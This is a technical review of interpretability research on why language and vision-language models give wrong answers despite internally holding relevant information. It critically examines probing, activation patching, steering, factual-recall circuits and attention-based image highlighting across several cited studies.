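The model computes $Y$ from $H$, and processing a state cannot add information about $V$, so $\eta$ is at most 1. The same reasoning applies to a probe's prediction $f(H)$, which gives

$$I(V;H) - I(V;Y) \ge I(V;f(H)) - I(V;Y)$$

If the probe's prediction has more information about the correct value than the model's answer does, the right-hand side is positive, and the state must contain information that the answer lacks. Karim and colleagues call this a certificate that the model failed to use available information.

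The inequality is correct, but it doesn't account for whether the rest of the network could have read the information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with the sender's plans but are of little use to someone who can't decrypt them. Similarly, a probe trained on labelled states may have learned to decode information that the later layers can't. The inequality would hold with the whole prompt in place of $H$, since a short program could read the right value from the prompt every time. What a certificate implies therefore depends on where the probe reads. If it reads at the final layer, only the last rescaling and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ are left to process the information.

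The comparison is also uneven, because $Y$ is a single word and discards all information about the other candidates. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a simple counterexample. Suppose the right label $Z$ is 0 or 1, the state contains $Z$ exactly, and the two logits are 0 and $Z - 2$. The model always outputs label 0, because the second logit is −2 or −1. A probe of the state recovers $Z$ on every error, but so does reading the second logit. The information reached the output scores and was lost only when the model picked the highest one, which is a reason to use logit margins as a baseline for probes.

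They also tested this on Pythia 1.4B, using a similar task and 193 wrong answers. A classifier trained on the final state predicted the right word for 14.0% of them, and one trained on the candidate logits did so for 18.1%. They detected no advantage for the state, though with only 20 training examples per word they could have missed one.

Karim and colleagues' figures don't quite complete the certificate either. From Qwen2.5 3B's candidate accuracy of 25.5%, they calculate that the used information is at least 0.45 nats, but they would need an upper limit to show that information went unused. Low accuracy doesn't provide one, because a model that always answered "banana" when the right value was "apple", and "cherry" when it was "banana", could have an accuracy of zero while its answers revealed the right value perfectly. Their figure for the probe, 2.32 nats, covers only the binding errors,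 and they describe it as a proxy, not a formal bound. The calculation doesn't prove that the gap is real, but it probably is, since there is no sign that the model's wrong answers encode the right ones in this way.

The same framework includes a "bits-to-trust" figure for how much the evidence has to change the model's behaviour. The researchers replace the assignment with "[REDACTED]" and call the chance of a right answer without it the pseudo-prior. In their worked example, the evidence has to raise that chance from 0.05 to 0.90, which requires at least

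$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.05} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.95} \approx 2.60 - 0.23 \approx 2.38 \text{ nats}$$

This is about 3.4 bits. The paper gives 2.25 nats and 3.2 bits, an arithmetic slip that doesn't affect any of the experimental results.

### What the probe recovered

Karim and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the correct value from the last token's state, and report results only for Qwen2.5 3B. For each row below, they trained a probe on half of 800 prompts and tested it on the binding errors in the other half. The last column gives the chance of guessing correctly among the values assigned in the prompt.

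| Task | Distance | Model accuracy | Probe, layer 0 | Probe, layer 18 | Probe, layer 35 (final) | Guess among values in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-key | 256 | 20.0% | 1.9% | 8.3% | 73.9% | 50% |
| Two-key | 512 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 2.9% | 39.0% | 50% |
| First-value | 256 | 6.9% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 35.4% | 33% |
| First-value | 512 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33% |

Karim and colleagues compare the probe with a chance level of 2%, and 73.9% is about 37 times that. But a probe that only detected which words the prompt had assigned, and chose among them at random, would score 50% or 33%. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) uses this stricter baseline on a similar task. By that standard, only the 73.9% is clearly above chance. The 35.4% is close to chance, and the two results at 512 tokens are below it.

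The probe's score of 39.0% is below the stricter baseline, so it is weak evidence that the state distinguished the requested value from its competitor. The state may still have contained some information about the right value, since 39.0% is far above 2% and the probe, with only about eight training examples per word, may have missed a good deal.

The probe is also least accurate where the model fails most. On the two-key task, doubling the distance lowered the model's accuracy from 20% to zero and nearly halved the probe's. If the model had only failed to use a value it held, the probe should have stayed accurate. The decline suggests that less information about the right value reached the last token, which is a locating failure. Karim and colleagues report no probe results at 1,024 tokens, the distance at which they made their most striking repair.

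Even the 73.9% has an alternative explanation. In both tasks, the question stays the same, and the right value is always the first one assigned and the one the filler doesn't repeat. A probe could learn to read either feature without the state containing any link between KEY1 and "apple".

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) makes the near-chance results at layer 18 less surprising. It patched the last token's state in nine models that had to retrieve one of several paired items. It found that the models first build up pointers to the right item in that state, such as the item's position in the list, and retrieve the item itself later. In Gemma 2 2B, the pointers build up in layers 16 to 18 of 26. A probe trained to identify the word could therefore fail at a middle layer even when the model goes on to answer correctly.

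Still, if the value appears at the last token only in the second half of the network, the diagnosis can't mean that the model held it there from early on and then lost it. Results from just three layers can't show how many layers were left to use the value once it arrived. Comparing the same layers on correct answers would show whether the value arrives later or more weakly in the failed runs, but the published table covers only the errors.

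### Copying states from successful runs

For patching, Karim and colleagues paired each failed prompt with one that had the same keys and values in the same positions but random tokens as filler. They copied the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time from the successful run into the failed one, and measured how much of the margin between the right value and its competitor this restored. They tested the last eight layers with about 160 pairs per model at 256 tokens. They used the two-key task for Qwen and the first-value task for the other models.

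| Model | Highest recovery from an attention layer | Recovery from the final MLP layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 0.18 (layer 33) | −0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.23 (layer 21) | 0.07 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 0.36 (layer 25) | −0.19 |

Karim and colleagues summarize the pattern as late attention restoring the right value and late MLPs corrupting it, but Llama's final MLP layer helped slightly, as did four of Qwen's late MLP layers.

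The attention result suggests that the failure occurs at the locating stage. If the attention output from a successful run improves the failed one, the failed run's attention had delivered too little of the right value or too much of the competitor. An experiment on single heads in Gemma supports this and shows that attention contributed to the error. Removing one head in layer 25 during the failed runs raised the right value's margin over its competitor by 0.51 logits, as expected if that head was copying the wrong value. Removing another head, in layer 22, lowered the margin by 0.32 logits.

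The MLP result is harder to interpret than the summary suggests. A negative score means that the successful run's MLP output was worse for the right value than the failed run's output, which it replaced. If anything, this suggests that the failed run's MLP was doing less harm, so the score doesn't show that it caused the error.

The negative scores could reflect normal behavior of late MLPs. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that late MLP layers in a 7-billion-parameter model often lower the logit of the leading token, and do so less when the attention layers promoting that token are removed. The late MLP would therefore lower the logit of "apple" in a successful run, where "apple" leads, and of "banana" in a failed one. Copying the MLP's output from the successful run into the failed run would lower "apple" further and remove the reduction in "banana", so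 the score would be negative even if the MLP worked the same way in both runs.

Layers often counteract each other. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's contributions in five of seven model families. The effect is strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, so it is probably not the direct cause here, but it means that a negative contribution is poor evidence of a fault. A better test would be to neutralize the late MLPs in the failed runs and check whether "apple" overtakes "banana".

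### Restating the value

Karim and colleagues inserted a short statement of the correct assignment every 128 tokens in the filler before the question, a method they call oracle checkpointing. At a distance of 1,024 tokens, this raised Qwen2.5 3B's score on the two-key task from 0 out of 400 to 399 out of 400. On the first-value task at the same distance, accuracy rose from 0% to 76.3% for Qwen and from 0.3% to 91.5% for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct.

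The gain does not show that the original failure was at the use stage. Adding about eight copies of the assignment, the last of them near the question, makes the model's search much shorter. It also makes the right value more recent and more frequent, which helps it compete with the 12 repetitions of the wrong one. The copies would help if the model had never located the original assignment, and they could also help if it had located the assignment but given it too little weight. The gain is ambiguous in the same way as one from asking a model to recite the evidence first, except that here the experimenter supplies the right value.

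Karim and colleagues' own theory attributes the gain from restating to an increase in available information. They model distance as a chain that loses some information at each step, and say that restating resets this distance. If so, restating helps mainly by bringing more evidence to the last token, which supports a locating failure more than the diagnosis in their abstract. However, the chain is a doubtful model of a transformer, because the last token can attend directly to the first assignment without passing through the filler.

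Restating the value also helped when no filler separated it from the question. In a more natural task based on notes, with the answer options in random order, Gemma 2 9B scored 33.0% without the restatement and declined to answer 49.0% of the time. Restating the value raised its score to 100%. Llama 3.1 8B gained less, from 43.5% to 51.0%. Part of the benefit must therefore come from something other than reducing the distance to the value, such as clarifying what kind of answer the prompt requires.

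Restating barely helped Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on the first-value task at 2,048 tokens, raising its accuracy from 0% to 0.3%. Karim and colleagues attribute this to gating, since the model no longer output candidate words. But the average ValueGap was still −1.35 after restating, so the right value usually also scored below another candidate.

A natural control is to insert a statement in the same format with different content. Karim and colleagues describe two such controls, one with an irrelevant statement and one with a statement that gives the competitor's value. Their software supports both, but they don't report results for either.

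Ravulapalli and colleagues ran a version of the second control. They used a probe to decode the value from the model's state, then restated the decoded value before the question. Accuracy rose by 20.5 points on average across six models. A wrong value in the same format lowered accuracy in all 18 runs, by 9.6 points on average, so the format alone evidently does not explain the gain on their task. But a correct statement next to the question still helps the model both locate the value and use it.

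### Changing which value the question asks for

Ravulapalli and colleagues also addressed the problem of a fixed question. Their prompts listed eight pairs of a noun and an action word, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one of the nouns. Across the 14 models that made enough errors, a probe identified the right action on about 32% of the wrong answers, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing among the actions in the prompt. The figure was 21.8% for Qwen2.5 3B, the model in Karim and colleagues' probe results.

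A test of what the probe was reading kept the list the same and varied which noun the question asked about. A probe that detected only which actions were present, or which came last, would have stayed at 12.5% accuracy. The actual probe averaged about 50% across the 16 models, so the state usually contained some information about the action that the question asked for. This test covered right and wrong answers together, so it supports the result on errors only indirectly.

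They then steered eight models towards the probe's answer whenever it differed from the model's. Accuracy rose in all eight, by 16.8 points on average. The gain was 43.0 points for Pythia 1.4B and 4.0 for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. Random pushes of the same size repaired far fewer errors. Steering towards the probe's answer is useful because it can repair errors without knowing the right answer, but it also changed some right answers to wrong ones, up to 36% of them in one model.

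The gain from steering is weaker evidence about what the model's state already contained, because steering towards a word can add that word to the state even if it was not there before. This effect can be large. At an early stage of Pythia 1.4B's training, Ravulapalli and Chadha found that steering towards the right word repaired 239 of 298 errors, while steering towards the word the probe picked repaired 56. The two interventions are identical when the probe is right, so the probe had not picked the right word in at least 183 of the repaired errors.

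The better evidence that the model encodes the right pairing but misreports it is therefore the probe's accuracy on errors and the results from the changed questions. Ravulapalli and colleagues also measured how strongly the output responded to small changes along the direction that encodes the pairing, and found that the response was no weaker on wrong answers. This counts against the later layers being unable to read the information, at least on their task, but doesn't explain why the model gave the wrong word.

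Their result does not extend to every kind of assignment. When a later instruction replaced an earlier value, the probe's accuracy on Pythia 1.4B's errors fell to near that of guessing among the values in the prompt. The probe also did no better than guessing among those values on Karim and colleagues' first-value task, which reassigns a key too.

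## Recalling facts stored in the weights

When the evidence is in the prompt, an experimenter can move it, restate it or delete it. But if someone asks a model who owns Beats Music, the prompt contains only the question, and the evidence is in the model's weights. To locate it, the model has to compute the fact from those weights and bring it to the last token, where it produces the answer.

### From a name to an answer

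Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced this process in two older models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). For each model, they used about 1,200 unfinished sentences that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the next word is "Apple".

The process starts with enrichment, in which early MLP layers add many attributes of Beats Music to the residual stream at the last token of the name. That vector can't depend on the question, because attention at each token covers only that token and earlier ones, and "is owned by" comes later. The vector might therefore point towards "Apple", "streaming" and "headphones" at once. When Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the name "Iron Man" in GPT-2, the top tokens included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the upper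 layers, almost half of the top 50 tokens were words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Zeroing the early MLP outputs lowered that share by about 88%, while zeroing the attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%.

In the extraction step that follows, information about the relation first moves from the other words in the sentence to the last token, "by". Attention heads in the upper layers then read the enriched vector and write "Apple" at the last token. Blocking attention from the last token to the name in these layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. In 68.2% of the sentences tested on GPT-2, the attention output of at least one layer had the final answer as its top token.

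Extraction does more than copy the answer from the name's vector. When extraction occurred, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in that vector, out of roughly 50,000 tokens, but first in the attention output. In 30.2% of GPT-2's extractions, an attention head's own weights linked the name to the answer, so some heads may store part of the fact they appear to retrieve.

Enrichment and extraction both belong to the locating stage, because until extraction "Apple" is only one of many associations in a vector at another position. A model that enriches the name but extracts the wrong attribute has failed to locate the evidence, even though it "knew" the answer in a loose sense.

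### Sorting errors by the rank of the right answer

Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, applied the same account to wrong ones. They took about 80,000 queries, such as "The headquarter of Strait Shipping is located in", from ParaRel, a dataset of facts with hand-written phrasings. They kept only relations with a single right answer.

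For each wrong answer, they applied the logit lens to the MLP output at the subject's last token, layer by layer, and recorded the best rank that the right answer reached. If the right answer reached the top 1% of the vocabulary in some layer, they counted the error as an extraction failure, and otherwise as an enrichment failure.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank needed for the top 1% | Enrichment failures | Extraction failures |
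|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 49.7% | 320 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 24.8% | 502 | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J 6B | 26.6% | 502 | 67.3% | 32.7% |

Rank 320 is a generous standard for counting an answer as retrieved, since 319 other tokens can score higher. The answer also needs to reach that rank in only one layer. If ranks were random and independent across Llama 2's 32 layers, 1 − 0.99³² = 27.5% of right answers would pass by chance. The layers are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. Many ParaRel answers are also countries, cities or languages, and a company's name could raise the scores of many place names at once. A better baseline would be how often another company's headquarters reaches the top 1%.

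A stricter cut-off would reclassify some extraction failures as enrichment failures, and nothing in the network determines where the cut-off should be. Most correctly answered queries pass the rule, but the average rank of about 1,000 that Geva and colleagues found for successful extractions would fail it. The two measurements aren't directly comparable, because Geva and colleagues ranked the answer in the whole residual vector at the layer in question, and because a few very poor ranks can raise an average. Even so, attention heads evidently can extract some answers that rank below the cut-off in the vector they read, so failing the rule doesn't prove that the fact was missing.

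Some of the supposed errors are also doubtful. In one published example, Llama 2 gives "Russia" to complete a sentence about where Vladimir Nabokov was born. This counts as an extraction failure because the dataset's answer is "Germany", but Nabokov was born in Saint Petersburg. In another, the model continues "Korrespodent is formed in" with "April" instead of a country, which may reflect the prompt's ambiguity more than a gap in the model's knowledge.

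Extraction fails in both classes of error, and in one of them enrichment fails as well. Yu and colleagues measured how strongly the attention output at the last token favoured the right answer over other attributes of the subject, and on average it failed to single out the right answer in both classes. They accept that poor enrichment inevitably harms extraction. For Llama 2, the split suggests that both steps failed in about 22% of errors and only extraction failed in the other 78%. The split doesn't show how many errors better enrichment would repair.

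The classes do differ in behaviour. Adding random noise to the subject's name moved the model towards the right answer, by Yu and colleagues' criterion, in 55% of trials for extraction failures but only 14% for enrichment failures. They also report that the models were less certain in enrichment failures, but their figures suggest the opposite, by a small margin. The average entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is higher when a model is less certain, was 4.54 for enrichment failures and 4.76 for extraction failures.

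### Which run received the patch

Yu and colleagues then used activation patching to test the split. They scored each run by the log ratio between the probabilities of the wrong answer $o'$ and the right answer $o$:

$$y = \ln \frac{p(o')}{p(o)}$$

One run used the original query, which the model got wrong. Another added noise to the subject's name, and the researchers kept the noise samples that lowered $y$ enough. A final run combined the two by copying a single MLP or attention output between them.

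The paper describes the direction of this copy in two incompatible ways. In its numbered steps, a state from the original, wrong run is copied into the noised run. In the next paragraph, the noised run's state replaces the one in the wrong run, which should make the model more accurate. The formula doesn't show which is correct. It subtracts the wrong run's score from the patched run's score, and the paper calls the result a decrease in error, although a positive result would be an increase.

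If copying the wrong run's state into the noised run has a large effect, that state was sufficient for the error; if replacing it with the noised state has a large effect, it was necessary. Either way, the effects differed clearly by layer. The largest effects came from lower MLP layers at the subject's last token for enrichment failures, and from upper attention layers at the query's last token for extraction failures.

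The patch doesn't test whether knowledge was missing in either direction, because random noise can't supply a fact. The noised runs also weren't reliably truthful. The stated criterion, $y < 1$, allows the wrong answer to be up to 2.7 times as likely as the right one. An appendix reports that the accepted noise lowered $y$ from 11.7 to 2.3 on average, which fails that criterion and leaves the wrong answer about ten times as likely. The experiment therefore mostly identifies components that push towards the wrong answer. This fits the account of extraction failures better than the account of enrichment failures, which attributes errors to missing knowledge.

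ParaRel's alternative phrasings offer a cleaner test. "Beats Music is owned by" and "Beats Music belongs to" begin with the same tokens, so at each layer the two prompts have the same vector at the end of the name. If a model completes one correctly and the other wrongly, enrichment of the name can't explain the difference. Copying attention outputs from the successful phrasing into the failed one would then show whether extraction caused the failure.

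### Repairs in the wrong place

Yu and colleagues also used their diagnosis to design a training method that rewards MLP outputs for promoting the right answer and attention outputs for favouring it over the wrong one. They tested the method on paraphrases of real search queries from the Natural Questions dataset that Llama 2 had originally got wrong. Accuracy reached 47.6%, compared with 41.8% after ordinary training on the same answers. But the method adjusts the MLP and attention outputs of layers 20 to 25, while the patching had linked enrichment failures to lower MLP layers. The training also supplies the right answers, so the model may have learned facts it lacked.

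Even a repair in the right layer would be weak evidence for the diagnosis. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared where a fact appears to be stored with where researchers can change it, using 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. To find each fact, they used causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject's name, restores the original MLP outputs a few layers at a time and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. To change it, they used ROME, which edits the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer.

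Edits were generally no more successful in layers with stronger tracing effects. They should have been if facts were easiest to edit where they are stored. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was close to zero in most layers, and −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual target. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

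ROME's average success scores were above 96% in every tested layer but the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The finding also held for other editing methods and goals, where the choice of layer explained less of the variation. Across all of them, tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points more than the choice of layer alone. One of the larger gains came when the edit had to produce the right answer from the same noised name that tracing uses. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers contribute. Changing an answer by editing a layer therefore doesn't show that the original fact, or the original fault, was in that layer.

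### Answers that a probe recognises

Stronger claims that models know facts they don't state come from probes that score finished answers. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes on the model's state at an answer's key tokens, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, to predict whether the answer was correct. On TriviaQA, the probe for Mistral 7B Instruct had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best score based on the logits. The gap was smaller for Llama 3 8B Instruct, at 0.83 compared with 0.79. Probes trained on one task rarely beat the logits on a task that needed a different skill.

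To compare the probe with the model's behaviour, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and chose the one the probe scored highest. This raised accuracy on all three tasks. The gain was 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions where the model usually answered wrongly but occasionally gave the right answer. These groups have low baselines by construction. If only 3 of 30 samples are right, a random choice succeeds 10% of the time, and any useful score will do much better. A probe could also succeed by rejecting answers the model is uncertain about, without any information that favours the right one.

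*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) addressed this weakness by comparing answers to the same question. Its measure of knowledge, $K$, is the share of pairs in which a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, like an AUROC calculated within a single question.

The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. When asked which company produces the Volvo B58, Gemma 2 9B usually outputs "BMW". Pairing each of the two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of four wrong ones gives eight pairs.

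| Score for each answer | Pairs ranked correctly | $K$ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of generating it | 3 of 8 | 0.375 |
| The same, adjusted for length | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |
| Probability of "True" when asked if it is correct | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| Probe on the internal state | 8 of 8 | 1 |

Gekhman and colleagues count knowledge as hidden if an internal score gives a higher average $K$ than any score based on the output probabilities. They tested three models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the right answer from a database if it was missing. The probe had a higher average $K$ than the best output-based score in all 12 combinations of model and relation. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. It was 57% for Gemma 2 9B and 14% for Llama 3 8B. In 9% of questions,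 the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

As in the key-value task, only the probe was trained, here on questions about the same four relations. The definition requires the best possible output-based score, and a classifier trained on output probabilities might have come closer to that than the untrained scores did. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) finds that most so-called hidden knowledge is already present in the output logits.

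When the model never produced the right answer, that answer was also the only one taken from the database, which creates another problem. The probe was trained on right answers that were the model's top choices and wrong answers that were sampled at high temperature and so were more random. It may have learned partly to prefer clean, conventional names. Adding a false name from the same database, such as another real author, would test this.

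Even a perfect probe of this kind measures recognition. It reads a state that the model computes after the candidate answer is already in the text, so it can't show that the answer was available when the model began to respond. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples also raised average accuracy only modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the missing right answers to the samples brought accuracy to 32.0%, but those answers came from outside the model.

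### Facts that depend on how the question is put

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) looked for the same kind of gap without using internal states, so they could include closed models. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model "encodes" a fact if it can supply the fact after reading the passage that precedes it in the original article. It "knows" the fact if it can also answer four questions about it. Two of these reverse the direction, such as by asking which band first played at a given club instead of where the band first played. A model succeeds if more than half of the gradable answers among eight samples are correct.

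GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both since superseded, encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall roughly a quarter to a third of them without written reasoning. When models trained to reason did so, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they encoded but could not otherwise recall, compared with at most 20% of the facts they did not encode. Calderon and colleagues suggest that some hidden knowledge may be of this kind, recalled in the right context but not in response to a plain question.

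However, the definitions exaggerate the gap between encoding a fact and knowing it. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tests, but as knowing it only if it passes all four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would encode 99% of facts and know only 66%. Results on individual kinds of question are more informative. GPT-5 met the standard on direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, and on reversed questions for 74%. When the models could choose from a list, reversed questions were generally no harder than direct ones. This is consistent with models failing to locate the fact when the question is reversed, although a list also makes it easier to guess or to eliminate wrong answers.

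### Moving a state to an earlier layer

Questions that chain two facts allow a causal test of whether a model recalls a fact too late to use it. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model first needs the performer, John Lennon, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied cases where six models from the Llama and Pythia families could give each fact separately but failed on the combined question. They excluded questions that a model could answer with part of the chain missing.

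Biran and colleagues read the states with Patchscopes, a method that copies a state into a separate prompt and has the model describe it. In many failed cases, they could read the intermediate answer, such as "John Lennon" at the end of "Imagine", mostly in early layers. In four of the six models, this answer first appeared later on average in failures than in successes, for example at layer 11.9 instead of 8.9 in Llama 3 8B. They propose that the model sometimes identifies the name only after the layers that could have retrieved the spouse.

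The back-patching test copies a state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position, then reruns the rest of the network on the same prompt. The state therefore passes through some layers a second time. Because the copied vector comes from the failed run, it adds no outside information, unlike restating the evidence or steering towards the right answer. Back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of the errors for at least one pair of layers, depending on the model and position.

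This range is a best case, because the researchers identified the successful pair by checking the answers. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs. If each had an independent 0.2% chance of producing the right answer by accident, 63% of errors would count as repaired. Nearby pairs behave alike, so luck probably accounts for fewer repairs than that, but the result needs a baseline, such as patching in a state from an unrelated prompt. The successes did cluster in particular layers, which somewhat supports the timing account.

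Using Patchscopes, the researchers also found the final answer at the last token in 33–65% of the failed cases. This does not establish that the models had the answer and misreported it, because the model may work out the answer during the extra pass that Patchscopes requires. The researchers also tried every combination of source and target layer and sampled three descriptions for each, which amounts to about 3,000 attempts in a 32-layer model.

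Later work found that the final answer can become readable before the intermediate names that lead to it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four chained facts. On four-fact questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer first became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, while the first intermediate name became readable at the subject at layer 5.6. They did not find this reversed order on two-fact questions. They attribute failures to weak early recall of the later facts and weak extraction by deep attention layers. On their account, back-patching helps by strengthening early recall, and failures need not be caused by the intermediate name appearing late.

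*Back Attention* (2025) traces many failures on two-fact questions to the step where the model extracts the final attribute and competing answers reduce the correct answer's lead. Giving lower layers access to the states of higher layers raised accuracy on five datasets and four models. This is stronger evidence that such access helps than results obtained by choosing the best case separately for each question, although the new connections may also help with weaknesses unrelated to timing.

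Swapping the intermediate fact would help separate the two accounts. A researcher could choose one pair of layers using half of the questions and use the same pair for the rest, then back-patch the state at the end of "Imagine" with one from a prompt about another performer's song. If the model named the other performer's spouse, it would be using the performer's identity to find the second fact. If it still answered "Yoko Ono", the early layers would probably be recalling the final answer in some other way.

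## Wrong answers about the right part of an image or recording

A person can draw a box around the evidence in an image, whereas nobody can point to the place in a model's weights that stores the owner of Beats Music. A researcher can therefore check whether a model attended to the box before answering wrongly. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for vision-language models in *Seeing but Not Believing* and found that the deeper layers attended to the right part of the image even on wrong answers. They concluded that the models often perceive the evidence but fail to use it.

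### Attention inside the box

The attention heads of a vision-language model can attend to image patches as well as words. Liu and colleagues averaged the attention weights over all heads in a layer. They divided the average weight on one group of tokens by the average over the whole input, so a score of 0.6 means tokens in the group receive 60% of the average attention. Early layers attended mostly to the question. Deeper layers gave more weight to the image than early layers did, but still less per token than to the text.

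Human annotators for the VisualCoT dataset drew a box around the region of each image that supports the answer. The questions were about text in photographs, scanned documents, receipts and infographics, and any image patch that overlapped a box counted as evidence. In six models from the LLaVA, Qwen and Gemma families, the deeper layers gave evidence patches more attention than other patches, whether or not the model answered correctly. When the models failed, they sometimes invented an answer and sometimes replied that the image did not contain one.

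To find the layers that did this best, Liu and colleagues computed an AUROC for how well each layer's attention ranked evidence patches above the rest. The best layers averaged between 0.79 and 0.85 over the four datasets, depending on the model. These averages include both right and wrong answers. Also, much of a receipt is blank paper, so a head that attended equally to all the printed text would score above 0.5 without picking out the right line. Asking a different question about the same image would show how much of the attention depends on the question.

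### Darkening the rest of the image

Liu and colleagues then used the attention to change the image. They averaged the attention of the best 10% of layers into a map of the image, removed isolated spikes, blurred the map and used it to darken the patches with little attention:

$$\text{new pixel} = \big(\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,e\big) \times \text{old pixel}$$

Here $e$ is the attention score of that part of the image, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. A part with a score of 0 keeps half its brightness, and a part with a score of 1 keeps all of it. The model then answers the question again from the altered image. The table gives the average exact-match scores over the four datasets.

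| Model | Original image | Highlighted image | Source of the attention map |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 38.5 | 49.6 | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 49.4 | 54.1 | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 73.4 | 78.4 | Itself |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 69.3 | 75.8 | Itself |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.6 | 61.2 | Itself |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69.3 | 75.3 | Itself |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 79.3 | 83.2 | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
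| InternVL3.5 14B | 79.3 | 82.9 | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |

The average gain across the eight models was 5.67 points. Four of the models used an attention map from Qwen2.5-VL 7B because extracting their own attention took too much memory. Their gains, which include the largest, are therefore not evidence that a model failed to use what it had itself attended to. The four models that used their own attention still gained about 5.5 points on average.

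Liu and colleagues also changed the prompt when they highlighted the image, telling the model to use only words from the picture, especially those in the highlighted region. That instruction could help even without highlighting, since the answers to these questions are usually words in the picture. They tested a prompt that told the model to focus on the most relevant evidence in the original image, and it made almost no difference, but it did not restrict the model to words from the picture.

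The scores suggest that the restriction mattered. For LLaVA-NeXT 7B on text in photographs, word overlap with the right answer rose from 27.8 to 69.4, while exact match rose from 48.4 to 75.3. An exact match has perfect overlap, so the overlap score should be at least as high as the exact-match score. "Exact match" therefore probably includes longer answers that contain the right one, and some of the rise in overlap probably came from shorter answers.

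### Looking at a region and reading it

Liu and colleagues think that the model has perceived the evidence by the time its deeper layers attend to it, and that it fails afterwards. They suggest that the language part of the model relies too heavily on associations from its training text. In one example, the model wrongly linked "logitech" with "nano receiver", two terms that often occur together.

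A model can attend to the right region and misread it. Suppose the total on a receipt is $18.60 and the model answers $13.60. The question determines where the model should look, so its attention could be the same as for a right answer. The vectors for the image patches showing the total may never have distinguished the 8 from the 3. That would be a locating failure, as when a head puts most of its weight on clause 14 without copying the number.

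Liu and colleagues treat the similarity between right and wrong answers as their most striking result, but it also limits what attention can show about errors. If attention to the evidence is about equally high in both cases, it can't explain why the model got one right and the other wrong. The cause must be something the measure misses, which could be poor perception as easily as poor use of the evidence.

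Highlighting doesn't show whether a model failed to locate the evidence or failed to use it, for much the same reason that restating a value didn't. Darkening the rest of the image removes competing text and makes the search easier. It also suggests that there is something to find, which may discourage refusals. When Liu and colleagues left out the blurring step, the score fell by 5.1 points, almost as much as the average gain. They attribute the drop to the mosaic-like pattern that an unblurred map leaves on the image. The method evidently depends on how well the model perceives the altered image, but the drop doesn't show that better perception produces the gain.

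A simple test would be to cut out the marked region without enlarging it and ask the model to transcribe the text. If the model wrote $13.60 again, it probably could not read the digit. If it wrote $18.60, the digit was legible, but the model might still have failed to read it in the full image.

### Sharp attention and correct answers

In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the shape of an attention map predicts a correct answer in LLaVA-1.5 7B, PaliGemma 3B and Qwen2-VL 7B. For each map, they measured the number of separate regions with high attention and the entropy, which is low when a few patches hold most of the weight. Across 3,090 questions, the correlation with correctness was 0.001 for the number of regions and −0.012 for entropy.

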